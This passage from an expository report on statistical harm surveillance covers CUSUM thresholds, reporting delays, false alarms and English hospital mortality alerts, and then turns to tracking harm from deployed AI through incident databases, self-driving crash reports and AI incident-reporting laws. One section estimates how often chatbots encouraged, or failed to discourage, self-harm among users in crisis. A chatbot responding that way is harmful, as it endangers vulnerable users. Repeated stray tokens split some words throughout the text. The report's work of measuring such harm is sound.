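Harm that occurs sooner but no more often produces the same pattern as faster reporting. If the usual 10 patients per cohort die, but all within two weeks instead of four, the evidence for a doubling rises although the final number of deaths stays the same. Whether this is a false alarm depends on what the monitoring is meant to detect. The severity rate has not changed, but earlier harm can still be worse for the patient, as when an implant fails after one year instead of ten.

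The Biswas–Kalbfleisch chart and the CGR-CUSUM cannot make this distinction because they assume that the hazard rises by the same factor throughout follow-up. Other models relax this assumption. *Dynamic early identification of hip replacement implants with high revision rates* lets the shape of the hazard over time vary between patients. *Change Point Estimation in Monitoring Survival Time* describes a CUSUM based on an accelerated failure time model, in which a risk factor shortens or lengthens the time to death. Such a chart is designed to detect both earlier and more frequent harm.

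A danger that takes longer than usual to cause harm has the same effect as slower reporting. The first weeks of reports look normal, so the chart counts them as evidence against a doubling.

Loss to follow-up also hides harm. A patient who moves away may stay on the list as a survivor, so the expected harm keeps rising even though the monitor would never learn if the patient died. As with missing cases, the baseline already includes a constant loss, but a sudden change can cause a false alarm or hide a real rise in harm.

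If the monitor has the dates when patients leave, it can stop adding to their expected harm on those dates. This is correct only if patients who leave have the same risk as similar patients who stay. If the sickest patients transfer to another hospital, those who remain will have fewer deaths than expected and the chart will be too low.

Death can act in the same way when the outcome is implant failure, because the implant of a patient who has died can no longer fail. *Risk-adjusted CUSUM control charts for shared frailty survival models* (Begun, Kulinskaya and MacGregor, 2019) models death and implant failure together for hip replacements in the UK and allows their risks to be linked within each operating unit. Gomon and colleagues report that this study found no sign of dependence between death and repeat surgery. That supports treating deaths as ordinary departures when monitoring hip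 implants, but not when the same illness causes both the departure and the harm.

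## Choosing the threshold: detection speed against false alarms

A lower alarm threshold detects rises in severity sooner but produces more false alarms, whichever chart the monitor uses. The right threshold depends on how often severity rises, how much harm each week of delay causes, and how much work staff can put into false alarms.

### Measures that rank systems differently

Two common measures of false alarms are the average run length (the mean time to the first false alarm) and the probability of any false alarm within a fixed period. The first suits systems that run indefinitely, and the second suits those with an end date, such as the surveillance of a new vaccine. The two measures can rank systems differently. Suppose system A has a 1 in 139 chance of a false alarm every week, while system B has a 25% chance in its first week, because its early estimates are unstable, and a 0.5%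 chance in every later week. B has the longer average run length (151 weeks against 139) but is more likely to raise a false alarm in its first year (42% against 31%).

There are several ways to measure detection speed. The mean detection time weights every week of delay equally. The worst-case detection time, which Lorden used for the CUSUM, is calculated for a rise in severity that starts at the least favourable moment for the chart. The share of rises detected before a deadline is more useful if a response only helps within a certain time.

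The next table compares two of the earlier alarms for the worked example. One counts all reports that arrive in a week, and the other counts only reports from the newest cohort.

| | All reports, alarm at 19 | Newest cohort, alarm at 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Average run length | 139 weeks | 221 weeks |
| Chance of a false alarm within a year | 31% | 21% |
| Chance of catching a doubling in week 0 | 4% | 11% |
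| Chance of catching it by week 3 | 83% | 37% |
| Mean detection time | 2.5 weeks | 8.0 weeks |

The newest-cohort alarm wins on both false-alarm measures and in week 0. It loses badly on the other two measures.

In *Epidemic Surveillance Using an Electronic Medical Record*, Zheng, Gaff and colleagues (2014) found such a reversal in real records. They compared eight rules for finding patients with acute respiratory infections in a US veterans' health system. They then added a simulated influenza epidemic to the daily counts, starting in each of 52 weeks in turn, and measured the time to the first true alarm.

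One rule counted a patient as infected if either the diagnostic code or the text of the doctor's notes suggested an infection. It found 97% of infected patients, compared with 79% for codes alone, and had a better area under the ROC curve, a standard measure of how well a rule separates ill patients from others. Yet it detected the epidemic later at any given false-alarm rate. A rule that required both a code and matching text found only 69% of infected patients but detected the epidemic sooner, because it kept many uninfected patients out of the background count. For a health department willing to investigate 200 cases a year from false alarms, a variant of the stricter rule cut the detection time from 33 days to 20.

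Ordinary sensitivity, the share of true dangers that ever set off an alarm, also ignores timing. Gagne, Walker and colleagues (2012), in *An event-based approach for comparing the performance of methods*, argue that a comparison of drug-monitoring methods must consider accuracy, timeliness and how serious missed alarms are relative to false ones. Slides published by Brookings (2012) illustrate the approach with a hypothetical vaccine and 20 adverse events in each of ten quarters. Ordinary sensitivity would count an alarm after the third quarter, with 140 of the 200 events still ahead, the same as one after the ninth, with only 20 ahead.

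### The thresholds in the worked example

The table shows what happens when the monitor moves the single-week threshold for all reports up or down.

| Alarm at | One false alarm every | Chance of a false alarm within a year | Doubling caught by week 3 | Mean detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 reports | 37 weeks | 76% | 95% | 1.8 weeks |
| 18 reports | 70 weeks | 53% | 90% | 2.1 weeks |
| 19 reports | 139 weeks | 31% | 83% | 2.5 weeks |
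| 20 reports | 290 weeks | 16% | 74% | 2.9 weeks |
| 21 reports | 630 weeks | 8% | 63% | 3.4 weeks |

Raising the threshold by one report makes false alarms roughly half as frequent, but it also reduces timely detection, by more at higher thresholds. Timely detection falls by 5 percentage points when the threshold goes from 17 to 18 reports, and by 11 when it goes from 20 to 21.

Braca, Gaglione and colleagues (2020), in *Decision Support for the Quickest Detection of Critical COVID-19 Phases*, found a similar trade-off in the growth of daily cases in 14 countries. The rate of needless alarms fell exponentially as the accepted delay grew. This matches the rule for cumulative charts, where delay grows with the logarithm of the time between false alarms. At a rate of one needless lockdown every 27 years, the mean delay ranged from about three days for the Netherlands to just under 20 for Spain.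 These delays are too optimistic for real-time use, because the smoothing for each day used case counts from later days.

### Many series at once

A monitor usually watches more than one series. If 100 independent series each have the 19-report threshold, together they will produce about 0.7 false alarms a week, or 37 a year. To bring the total back to no more than one false alarm every 139 weeks, the monitor would have to raise each threshold to 25 reports. The chance of catching a doubling in any one series by week 3 would then fall from 83% to 22%.

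If the series are not independent, the average number of false alarms is the same, but the alarms will come in bursts. A newspaper story that prompts more reports everywhere could set off dozens of alarms in one week, with none for the rest of the year.

Merging the series would reduce false alarms but also hide local rises. If the ten weekly outcomes in the example came equally from ten hospitals and severity doubled at one of them, the expected total would rise only from 10 to 11. Whoever sets the threshold therefore also has to decide how finely to divide the data.

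Drug regulators face this problem on a large scale. *Active safety monitoring of new medical products using electronic healthcare data* (Gagne, Rassen and colleagues, 2012) describes systems that follow many products and outcomes at once and rely on algorithms to generate alerts. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* recommends objective criteria for choosing which combinations of drug and side effect to investigate, partly to keep the workload predictable.

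### How many alarms are real

If true rises are rare, most alarms will be false even when the false-alarm rate looks low. Let *r* be the chance that a rise begins in a given week, *d* the chance that the system catches it in time, and *a* the weekly chance of a false alarm. By Bayes' rule, the share of alarms that are real is approximately

*rd* / (*rd* + *a*).

Suppose severity doubles once every ten years on average, so *r* = 1/520. With a threshold of 19, *d* is 0.83 and *a* is 0.0072, so 18% of alarms are real. That share is 6% with a threshold of 17 and 43% with a threshold of 21. If doublings occur only once a century, the share for a threshold of 19 falls to 2%. Monitoring more series of the same kind does not change these percentages, because true and false alarms increase in the same proportion.

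The share of alarms that are real is sensitive to small errors in the false-alarm rate, *a*. *Automated real time constant-specificity surveillance for disease outbreaks* (Wieland, Brownstein and colleagues, 2007) tested five standard models on respiratory visits to a children's emergency department, using six years of data for training and six for testing. The models' false-alarm rates almost always varied with the day of the week, the month or the year, although users normally see only one average figure. In the worked example, if the false-alarm rate doubled in winter, the share of alarms that are real would fall from 18% to 10% in that season. Wieland and colleagues obtained a constant rate by modelling the variance of the counts separately from their mean.

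For rare errors such as mislabelled blood samples, *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical laboratories, also recommends reporting the share of alerts that are real and the manual work that alerts create, because overall accuracy can be high even when false alerts overwhelm staff.

A simulated test can also make this share look too high. In *Simulation-Based Evaluation of the Performances of an Algorithm*, Perrin, Durand and colleagues (2015) simulated 1,000 outbreaks of a cattle disease and added the deaths to French mortality records. Their algorithm compared each area with its own history, then searched for clusters of neighbouring areas with excess deaths. They set its thresholds to give fewer than four false alarms per half-year, which they considered a sustainable workload for veterinary services.

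The algorithm detected 73% of the outbreaks, in a median time of one week. It detected 15% of outbreaks with up to 100 deaths, 82% of those with up to 10,000, and all the larger ones. About one in three alarms corresponded to a real outbreak.

That last figure comes from a 65-week test period that always contained an outbreak. Without the simulated deaths, the records produced nine false alarms over the same period, so each outbreak must have added about five real alarms on average. If one such outbreak occurred per decade, there would be about 72 false alarms and five real ones, so fewer than 7% of alarms would be real. Perrin and colleagues had also removed unusually high counts from the records beforehand, so false alarms would probably be more frequent in practice. Their detection times don't include reporting delays, although farmers had up to seven days to report a death and quality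 checks took another week.

### Setting the threshold from costs

Instead of picking an acceptable false-alarm rate, the monitor can ask which threshold does the least damage overall. Let *K* be the cost of a needless response, *H* the harm from each week of late detection, *A* the average run length, *D* the mean detection time and *M* the average number of weeks between true rises. The average cost per week is then roughly

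*K*/*A* + *HD*/*M*.

In the worked example, each week that a doubling goes undetected eventually causes 10 extra serious outcomes. Suppose a response ends the danger at once and a doubling occurs every ten years. The best threshold is then 19 if a needless response is as bad as one to two serious outcomes, 20 if it is as bad as about two to five, and 21 if it is as bad as about five to 14. The best threshold is higher when doublings are rarer. If a needless response is as bad as two serious outcomes, the best threshold is 19 when doublings occur once a decade and 22 when they occur once a century.

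For a CUSUM chart, the logarithmic rule gives *D* ≈ ln(*A*)/*I*, where *I* is the mean evidence per week after the rise. The cost is then lowest when

*A* = *KMI*/*H*.

With *K* = 2, *M* = 520, *I* = 3.86 and *H* = 10, the best average run length is about 400 weeks. When the monitor sorts reports by cohort, late reports add a nearly fixed 1.5 weeks to the detection time. Every rise therefore does more harm before it is detected, but the best run length stays the same because no threshold can remove the extra delay.

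Using these formulas requires measuring very different consequences on a common scale. A false alarm may take a few hours of an analyst's time or lead to the closure of an entire city. *M* is often a guess as well, since a new kind of danger has no record of past occurrences. Trying a range of values at least shows which assumptions would change the decision.

Teklehaimanot, Schwartz and colleagues (2004), in *Alert Threshold Algorithms and Malaria Epidemic Detection*, counted how many cases an alert might have prevented, so they did not have to define a true epidemic. They used about ten years of weekly malaria counts from each of ten Ethiopian districts. They recorded an alert when cases exceeded a threshold for two weeks in a row, then ignored further alerts for six months. Cases above the seasonal average counted as preventable if they occurred during the eight weeks starting two weeks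 after the alert.

The thresholds in the table are percentiles of the counts for the same week in other years. The last column gives the preventable cases as a share of all excess cases.

| Threshold | Alerts per year | Preventable cases |
|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile | 0.46 | 25.9% |
| 90th percentile | 0.53 | 27.8% |
| 85th percentile | 0.72 | 31.9% |
| 80th percentile | 0.79 | 32.6% |
| 75th percentile | 0.90 | 31.2% |
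| 70th percentile | 0.97 | 29.7% |

The lowest thresholds produced more alerts but would have prevented fewer cases, because an alert during a minor rise used up the six months in which the system could have responded to a major one. Teklehaimanot and colleagues put the point of diminishing returns at 0.4 to 0.6 alerts a year, though these averages show a worthwhile gain up to about 0.7. The World Health Organization had recommended the 75th percentile, which on these data produced more alerts than the 85th with no extra benefit. Nobody sprayed houses or distributed drugs in response to these alerts, so the percentages are upper limits.

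Better data can both speed up detection and reduce false alarms. In *Design of effective outpatient sentinel surveillance for COVID-19 decision-making*, Toh, Runge and colleagues (2023) simulated a sudden increase in coronavirus transmission 500 times for each scenario. An alarm based on people with recent mild symptoms came two to six days earlier than one based on hospital admissions, provided the system captured at least a fifth of such people. It also produced fewer false alarms and averted more deaths for each extra day of restrictions.

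### The argument for acting before the evidence is strong

Parag and Donnelly (2022), in *Fundamental limits on inferring epidemic resurgence in real time*, argue that authorities should sometimes accept more false alarms because the start of a new epidemic wave is inherently hard to see. They study the reproduction number *R*, the average number of people whom each infected person infects. The information that case counts provide about *R* is

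*λ*/*R*,

where *λ* is a weighted count of recent infections. Before a new wave, infections are few and *λ* is small. Authorities usually impose restrictions when infections are numerous, so the resulting fall in *R* shows up much more clearly.

Parag and Donnelly simulated 1,000 epidemics for each of five diseases and compared the date real-time data showed a change with the date the complete data would have shown it. The lag was at least five to ten times longer for a resurgence than for successful control, even though the simulations assumed perfect reporting. Combining regions or age groups delayed detection of a resurgence further, because falling infections in one group could mask a rise in another. A 2023 follow-up, *Risk averse reproduction numbers improve resurgence detection*, tested an alternative to *R* on six COVID-19 data sets in which resurgences began locally before spreading.

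The argument applies only partly to severity. A rise from a very low rate of harm is also hard to detect, because few outcomes occur. But severity can rise while the number of cases is high, and then the evidence builds quickly. An epidemic also grows exponentially, so each week of delay does more harm than the last, whereas a severity rate that doubles and stays there does the same harm every week if the number of cases is steady. The case for acting on weak evidence is therefore strongest when the harm spreads or the number of people exposed is growing fast. Parag and Donnelly say that authorities must weigh early action against the cost of the intervention.

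### Did the English hospital alerts save lives?

Since 2007, Imperial College London has run monthly risk-adjusted CUSUM charts for 122 diagnoses and procedures at about 135 English hospital trusts (public bodies that each run one or more hospitals), or about 16,500 series in all. The designers feared that frequent false alarms would erode confidence in the system, so they chose a high threshold that gives each series a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per year.

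Cecil, Bottle and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, examined the 255 alerts the system generated between January 2011 and November 2013. Even with such a strict threshold, chance could explain up to 49 of them (19%). The true number may be higher, because the calculation assumes that all trusts have the same underlying mortality.

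The study followed deaths after 172 alerts that Imperial had sent to 93 trusts. In the year before an alert, the risk of death, relative to what patients' characteristics predicted, had risen by about 5% a month. It was 61% lower nine months after the alert and reached the expected level within 18 months. The timing suggests that the alerts were less successful than the size of this fall implies. The ratios below come from the average monthly deaths in the study.

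| Period | Observed deaths per month | Expected deaths per month | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three months of the year before the alert | 2.42 | 1.86 | 1.30 |
| Last three months, including the alert | 3.77 | 1.99 | 1.89 |
| First three months after the alert | 2.49 | 1.93 | 1.29 |
| Almost two years after the alert | 1.89 | 1.79 | 1.06 |

About 70% of the total fall occurred in the first three months, before most trusts had received the letter. Regression to the mean would produce this pattern. An alert usually follows a run of unusually high counts, and chance explains part of that rise, so the next counts tend to be lower whatever the hospital does.

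Visits to a sample of hospitals suggested that some may have noticed the problem themselves and acted before the letter arrived. The slower decline from 1.29 to 1.06 could also be due to better care. But the study had no control group, and it left out repeat alerts, which are more likely to reflect lasting problems. Cecil and colleagues conclude that they cannot tell whether the alerts reduced deaths or the decline was regression to the mean.

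*National hospital mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 204 alerts from the same years. The Care Quality Commission, England's health regulator, pursued 154 of them. When the trusts investigated, they found care that they could improve in 106 of these cases (69%), but failings that might have affected patients' outcomes in only 38 (25%). Half the cases involved errors in the hospital's coding of its records.

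The share of alarms that count as real therefore depends heavily on how "real" is defined. About four in five alerts probably reflected more than chance, about two in three investigations found something to improve, and one in four found a possible effect on patients. The two-in-three figure is hard to interpret without a comparison, because a careful review of patients' notes might find room for improvement in any hospital.

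### Graded responses

A monitor can make false alarms less disruptive by responding in steps. Crossing a low threshold triggers only a check of the data, for example for duplicate reports or a cleared backlog. If the check doesn't explain the rise, staff investigate individual cases before anyone stops an operation or withdraws a product.

In the worked example, an alarm threshold of 17 catches 95% of doublings by week 3, but only 6% of alarms are real. Suppose a quick check dismisses 90% of the false alarms and wrongly dismisses 10% of the real ones. The threshold and check together catch 86% of doublings, and 38% of the remaining alarms are real. A threshold of 21 without a check gives a similar share of real alarms (43%) but catches only 63% of doublings by week 3.

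*A nurse-centered edge–server wearable system for real-time monitoring of occupational stress* (2026) reports that a single-stage detector found 14 of 24 stressful events and raised 9.7 false alerts an hour. Adding a second stage to confirm alerts cut the false ones to 1.9 an hour without reducing the number of events found, but a second stage could not recover the ten events that the first had missed. With so few events, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 39% to 76%.

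A second check gains little unless it adds information beyond another high weekly count. Requiring 17 or more reports in each of two consecutive weeks gives one false alarm every 1,400 weeks and catches 55% of doublings by week 3. A single-week threshold of 22 has nearly the same false-alarm rate and catches 52%.

A graded response can also be too slow. The English alerts passed through a statistical threshold, a review at Imperial, the regulator's analysts and then the hospital. The letter went out a median of 15 weeks after deaths crossed the threshold, and investigations that included a review of patients' notes took a median of one year. A response this slow cancels any gain from a sensitive first step. When the harm could be severe and is easy to interrupt, it may be better to take a temporary, reversible measure during the investigation than to wait for its result.

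### Do frequent false alarms make people ignore true ones?

A common objection to sensitive thresholds is that staff who receive too many false alarms will stop responding (*alarm fatigue*). There is some support for this in the English records, where the regulator pursued 11 of 25 alerts (44%) when the same trust had already had an alert for the same condition in the previous 12 months, compared with 143 of 179 other alerts (79%).

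This may have been sensible, because investigations of repeated alerts found problems with care less often (in 52% of cases, compared with 75% for single alerts). The regulator may also have already been investigating the same problem. The regulator recorded no reason for most decisions, and both comparisons rest on fewer than 30 repeated alerts.

Other evidence suggests there was no general loss of interest. Several years after the system began, the regulator was still pursuing three-quarters of alerts, and trusts provided reviews of patients' notes in 90% of the cases it pursued. Senior hospital leaders told the researchers they found the alerts useful. But Imperial sent only about 68 letters a year across the whole country, with a regulator's backing, so we can infer little from the response to them about how staff respond when they receive ten alerts an hour and can dismiss them without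 explanation.

Neither English study varied the number of false alarms and measured how people responded, so the size of the effect is uncertain. In the worked example, lowering the threshold from 19 to 17 raises the share of doublings caught by week 3 from 83% to 95%, but makes false alarms almost four times as frequent. If this led staff to ignore more than about one true alarm in eight, the lower threshold would catch fewer doublings by week 3 than the higher one.

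## What is known about harm from deployed AI systems, and how late

The alarms described so far require a count of cases, dated reports of serious outcomes and the distribution of reporting delays. A hospital register can supply all three. For deployed AI systems, companies hold the usage counts, but journalists, courts or relatives often learn of the harm first. The table lists sources that an alarm could use.

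| Source | What it counts | Exposure | Delay | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Databases built from news | Incidents that journalists wrote about | None | Days to years | Everyone |
| California collision reports | Collisions of self-driving test cars | Miles driven, reported once a year | Up to ten days | Everyone |
| US federal crash reports | Crashes above a set level of damage or injury | None, so analysts must estimate it | First reports may be incomplete | Everyone |
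| Reports required by AI laws | Serious incidents, as each law defines them | Known to the developer | Days after the developer learns of the incident | Mainly regulators |
| User reports | Harm that a user notices and blames on the system | Known to the developer | Depends on when the user notices | Whoever receives the report |
| Developers' own logs | Conversations or actions with signs of danger | Total use | Recorded at once, but often recognised later | The developer |

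Only the California reports combine a mandatory count of harm with a public measure of exposure, and they cover one kind of AI system in one state.

### What reaches the public databases

The two best-known public collections are the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Both group news articles about the same event into one incident. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the database held 1,460 incidents in 2026, and the monitor held 9,218 incidents plus 5,312 "hazards" that could have led to harm.

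The two numbers differ partly because the two collections gather incidents differently. Volunteers submit articles to the AI Incident Database, and human editors check them. Just 123 named contributors supplied 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, so the count depends heavily on what a small group of people reads. The OECD monitor uses language models to sort articles from a news platform in four-day batches. If journalists write about an incident again months later, the monitor may count it again.

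An incident must pass six filters before it appears in either collection. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognise it as an AI failure, a record of it must survive, the record must reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition. If 70% of the incidents that reach each filter pass it, 12% of all incidents enter the database. If publicity then raises the share to 90% at two of the filters, 19% enter, and the number of recorded incidents rises by 65% although the harm has not changed.

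The filters also make some harms more likely to be recorded than others. Mengesha and colleagues expect the databases to capture sudden, dramatic harm to English-speaking consumers much more often than slow or diffuse harm, such as a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes for years. As with missing cases, an alarm can still work if this bias is stable, but not if it changes suddenly. Publicity can cause such a change, and the databases can themselves create that publicity. Abraham and colleagues describe an early 2026 blog post in which the AI Incident Database claimed that deepfake fraud had become a default business model. Four days later, a Guardian headline presented the claim as the finding of a study.

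### Self-driving cars: news against mandatory reports

The mean reporting delay of 170 days for self-driving incidents comes from 75 incidents in the AI Incident Database between July 2014 and February 2025. Some reports arrive years late, but the parameters of the lognormal distribution that Abraham and colleagues fitted to the delays imply a median of only about 17 days.

The mean may also overstate the delay that matters for an alarm, which is the time until the first usable report. The method calculates delays from the date of each of the 565 reports on the 75 incidents, so articles that look back on an old crash would raise the average even if the first article appeared the day after the crash.

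Abraham and colleagues propose three corrections before anyone interprets such counts. A nowcast first adds the incidents that the database has probably not received yet. Dividing by exposure then turns the count into a rate. Finally, a regression on Google search interest removes the part of the rise that publicity seems to explain. Statistical rules use the level and recent trend of the result to assign each month to one of six phases:

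- no evidenced occurrence
- rare occurrence
- rapid expansion without effective controls
- endemic and unmitigated (persistently high)
- endemic and mitigated
- rare and mitigated.

The self-driving case did not test the whole chain, because the researchers considered media spikes too short-lived to bias the series and left out the third correction. Mileage data covered only December 2020 to November 2024, so the phases for earlier years are based on counts not adjusted for mileage. The nowcast covered only the most recent six months, although about 18% of delays in the fitted distribution are longer than that.

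California's records allow an unusual check on the result. Companies that test self-driving cars there must report collisions within ten days and mileage every year, or face penalties. Abraham and colleagues compared these records with the news-based series from January 2019 onward.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Highest monthly count | 4 incidents in the news, 22 collisions in the mandatory reports |
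| Correlation in the same month | 0.12 |
| Highest correlation when one series is shifted by up to six months | 0.20, not statistically significant |
| Months assigned to the same phase | 15.3%, against 9.7% expected by chance |
| Abrupt changes found in the mandatory reports | 5, of which the news series showed 2 |

Shifting the news series by a few months did not bring it into line with the mandatory reports, so late reporting was not the main problem, and even a perfect nowcast would not have fixed the news data. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the news series because the mandatory reports include minor collisions that no newspaper would cover. The news series might track serious crashes better than it tracks all crashes, but there are too few serious crashes to tell.

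In October 2023, the two sources moved in opposite directions. Cruise suspended its self-driving cars after one of them dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions in the mandatory record fell almost to zero, while news coverage raised the news-based series. An alarm on the news-based series could have gone off just after Cruise had taken its cars out of service.

The database's severity labels are no better suited to an alarm. Of the 75 incidents, 33 are labelled "negligible", 39 "minor" and three "substantial". None is labelled "severe", although the series includes fatal crashes in 2016 and 2018. The labels rate national-security impact rather than injury, so a monitor who relied on them would have missed the deaths.

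During the four years with mileage data, the database recorded 39 incidents over 23.4 million miles, or 1.67 per million miles. The annual count stayed roughly flat, while the rate per mile fell slightly. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that the number of incidents reflects growing use rather than growing danger. The evidence for a falling rate is weak, since chance alone would produce a trend at least this strong about a quarter of the time (*p* = 0.27). The rate also divides incidents from several states by miles driven only in California.

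### Can experts do better than the models?

The corrected series agreed so poorly with the mandatory reports that Abraham and colleagues conclude statistical models by themselves cannot determine the phase of a harm. They want expert panels to decide, using the models as one input among several.

To show how this could work, they read the database's articles for California without looking at the mandatory reports. They left out Tesla vehicles because a human driver was supervising them, and identified three turning points: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's appearance in June 2022 and its withdrawal in October 2023. They found these in the text of the articles, and could not have found them from monthly counts of zero to four incidents.

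This is a demonstration rather than a test, because the researchers knew the industry's history when they picked the turning points and no independent panel repeated the exercise. They also assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so changes in the number of incidents mostly reflect miles driven. All three turning points are changes in how many cars were on the road. The assumption may be reasonable for self-driving cars, but it excludes the sudden rise in severity that an alarm is supposed to catch.

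The second case was deepfakes, for which the database had 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. The median delay after 2021 was one day, which may be partly because editors used the article's date when nobody knew when the deepfake first appeared. The researchers estimated exposure from the number of "stars" that users of the code-sharing site GitHub had given to eight deepfake tools, giving older stars less weight.

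The series, corrected for exposure and publicity, jumped in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. The raw count did not surge until 2023. This suggests that correcting for exposure can reveal a rise about a year before it becomes obvious in the raw count. But the method used the whole series, including years of data from after the jump, so the result does not show that a monitor could have raised an alarm in 2022.

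The jump remained when Abraham and colleagues varied the settings of their models, including how quickly older GitHub stars count for less. But every version still used stars to measure exposure, so all of them are wrong in the same way if stars are a poor guide to how many people make deepfakes.

The labelling of deepfakes after March 2022 supports their argument for human judgement. Their six-phase rules classified this period as endemic and *mitigated*, because the level was moderate and slowly falling. They called it *unmitigated* instead, because no outside measure had been shown to reduce the risk. The same data could therefore have received either label, and the two labels call for different responses. One earlier measure, a policy that TikTok introduced in August 2020, did coincide with a significant fall, but the database was then recording only about one incident every five months.

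They also point out that correctly diagnosing a harm may not make it possible to stop it. Uber stopped its self-driving tests within days after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, but nobody can recall deepfake software that thousands of anonymous people have already copied.

### Separate trends for harm and exposure

Mengesha and colleagues try to find out whether harm grew faster than exposure from one period to the next, without trying to date the change. The analyst first specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event counts, and over what period. The analyst then estimates total harm *H* and exposure *E* separately for each period. The ratio *H*/*E* is the harm per unit of exposure and serves as the severity rate.

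The directions of the two trends give four trajectories.

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per exposure rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm per exposure falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

When the data are too poor to establish either trend, the result is "unclassifiable". Sources rank in quality from direct measurement, through combinations of partial data, to expert guesses. If plausible values for a quantity span more than a factor of 100, the analyst should give no estimate. Otherwise, the analyst attaches an uncertainty factor *u* to each estimate *X*, so that the true value has a 95% chance of lying between *X*/*u* and *uX*. A computer draws many possible values from these ranges and calculates how often each trajectory occurs.

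Self-driving cars are one of the better-documented examples. US companies must report a crash to the federal road-safety agency if automated driving was on within 30 seconds of the crash and it involved, for instance, a hospital stay, a deployed airbag or a pedestrian being hit. Such reports rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but estimated mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million, so the rate fell from 9.4 to about 5.4 reports per million miles. The method gives a 91% probability that this case is mitigating.

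The least certain number is the mileage for 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimated it by scaling up figures from Waymo, the largest operator, using the average of two estimates of its share of all miles, 49% and 68%. Using either share alone would give a 2025 rate between about 4.4 and 7.5, which is still below the 2024 rate, so the conclusion does not change. The same crash can appear in several reports, but this would distort the comparison only if duplicates became more or less common.

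The method often fails when people cause harm on purpose, because attackers do not disclose how many attacks they attempt and victims rarely report the failed ones. Mengesha and colleagues therefore could not classify AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms or deepfake scams. Abraham and colleagues also lack a direct measure of exposure, but they accept GitHub stars as a substitute and draw a firm conclusion about deepfakes in general.

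### The chatbot self-harm case

The main example is US users seeking support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm. Harm occurs when the chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it. A language model searched the AI Incident Database for matching incidents and estimated how many harms each one represented.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching database entries | 2 | 12 |
| Harms that the entries represent | 2 | 10,014–110,025 |
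| Estimated conversations about self-harm (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% |

Two of the 12 entries for 2025 account for nearly all of the 10,014 to 110,025 harms. One was about chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote suicide and other harms. The other reported OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. This example classes those users as exposure rather than harm, so the count cannot be used even as a lower limit. The remaining entries included six individual cases and three reports of safety tests.

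A search of the OECD monitor found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. An alarm based on the raw entries would have responded to a nearly tenfold rise that was almost entirely repeated and general coverage.

The estimates in millions come instead from OpenAI's own logs. In October 2025, the company reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also published how often successive models gave undesirable answers in difficult conversations of this kind. Mengesha and colleagues read the rates from its charts as about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. They applied these figures to the estimated number of US users of all chatbots.

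On this basis, harm rose 1.7-fold and exposure threefold, so harm per conversation fell by almost half. With an uncertainty factor of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, the probabilities are 59% for mitigating, 32% for unclassifiable and 10% for escalating. This moderately supports the view that chatbots became safer per conversation while total harm grew.

The estimated level is much less certain than the direction. OpenAI measured the undesirable shares on conversations chosen to be challenging, so the shares for ordinary conversations were probably lower. The estimate also assumes that users of other chatbots behave like ChatGPT users and get answers of the same quality, which may not be true. Many of the best-known deaths involved teenagers, and some of the platforms most popular with them are built to agree with the user.

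Annual totals also don't show how harm changed within 2025. If user numbers grew steadily through the year, as the researchers assume, their figures imply about 640,000 harmful conversations in July and about 130,000 in December, roughly the same as in January 2024. Total harm was therefore higher in 2025 than in 2024, but the monthly number had fallen back by the end of the year. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and fall within a period. It would miss a sudden rise that somebody noticed and fixed within months, and would detect a lasting one only after the period had ended.

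The software for searching the databases waits three months for reports to arrive before it analyses a period. In the delay distribution for self-driving incidents, about a quarter of reports take longer. With delays like these, the more recent period would still look less harmful than it was, because some of its reports would not yet have arrived (right truncation).

Mengesha and colleagues conclude that incident databases will never be enough for private harms such as these, and that monitors need surveys and data from the companies. OpenAI's figures show that such data can be useful, but outsiders depend on what a company decides to publish. Nobody outside OpenAI could check the 0.15% figure, and the company reported the quality of its answers mostly in charts without exact values.

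### What developers must report, and how soon

Mandatory reports could reduce this dependence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a reporting system for harmful events because even well-designed safety rules cannot prevent all of them. The EU, California and New York have since taken steps toward requiring such reports. "Frontier" developers in the table are those that build the most capable general-purpose models.

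| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or disrupted critical infrastructure | In practice December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with its code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | August 2, 2025; for models already on the market by then, August 2, 2027 |
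| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days | January 1, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred | January 1, 2027 |

The European deadlines come from the summary in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026). The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Because an indirect link is enough, a chatbot's part in a suicide could qualify in principle.

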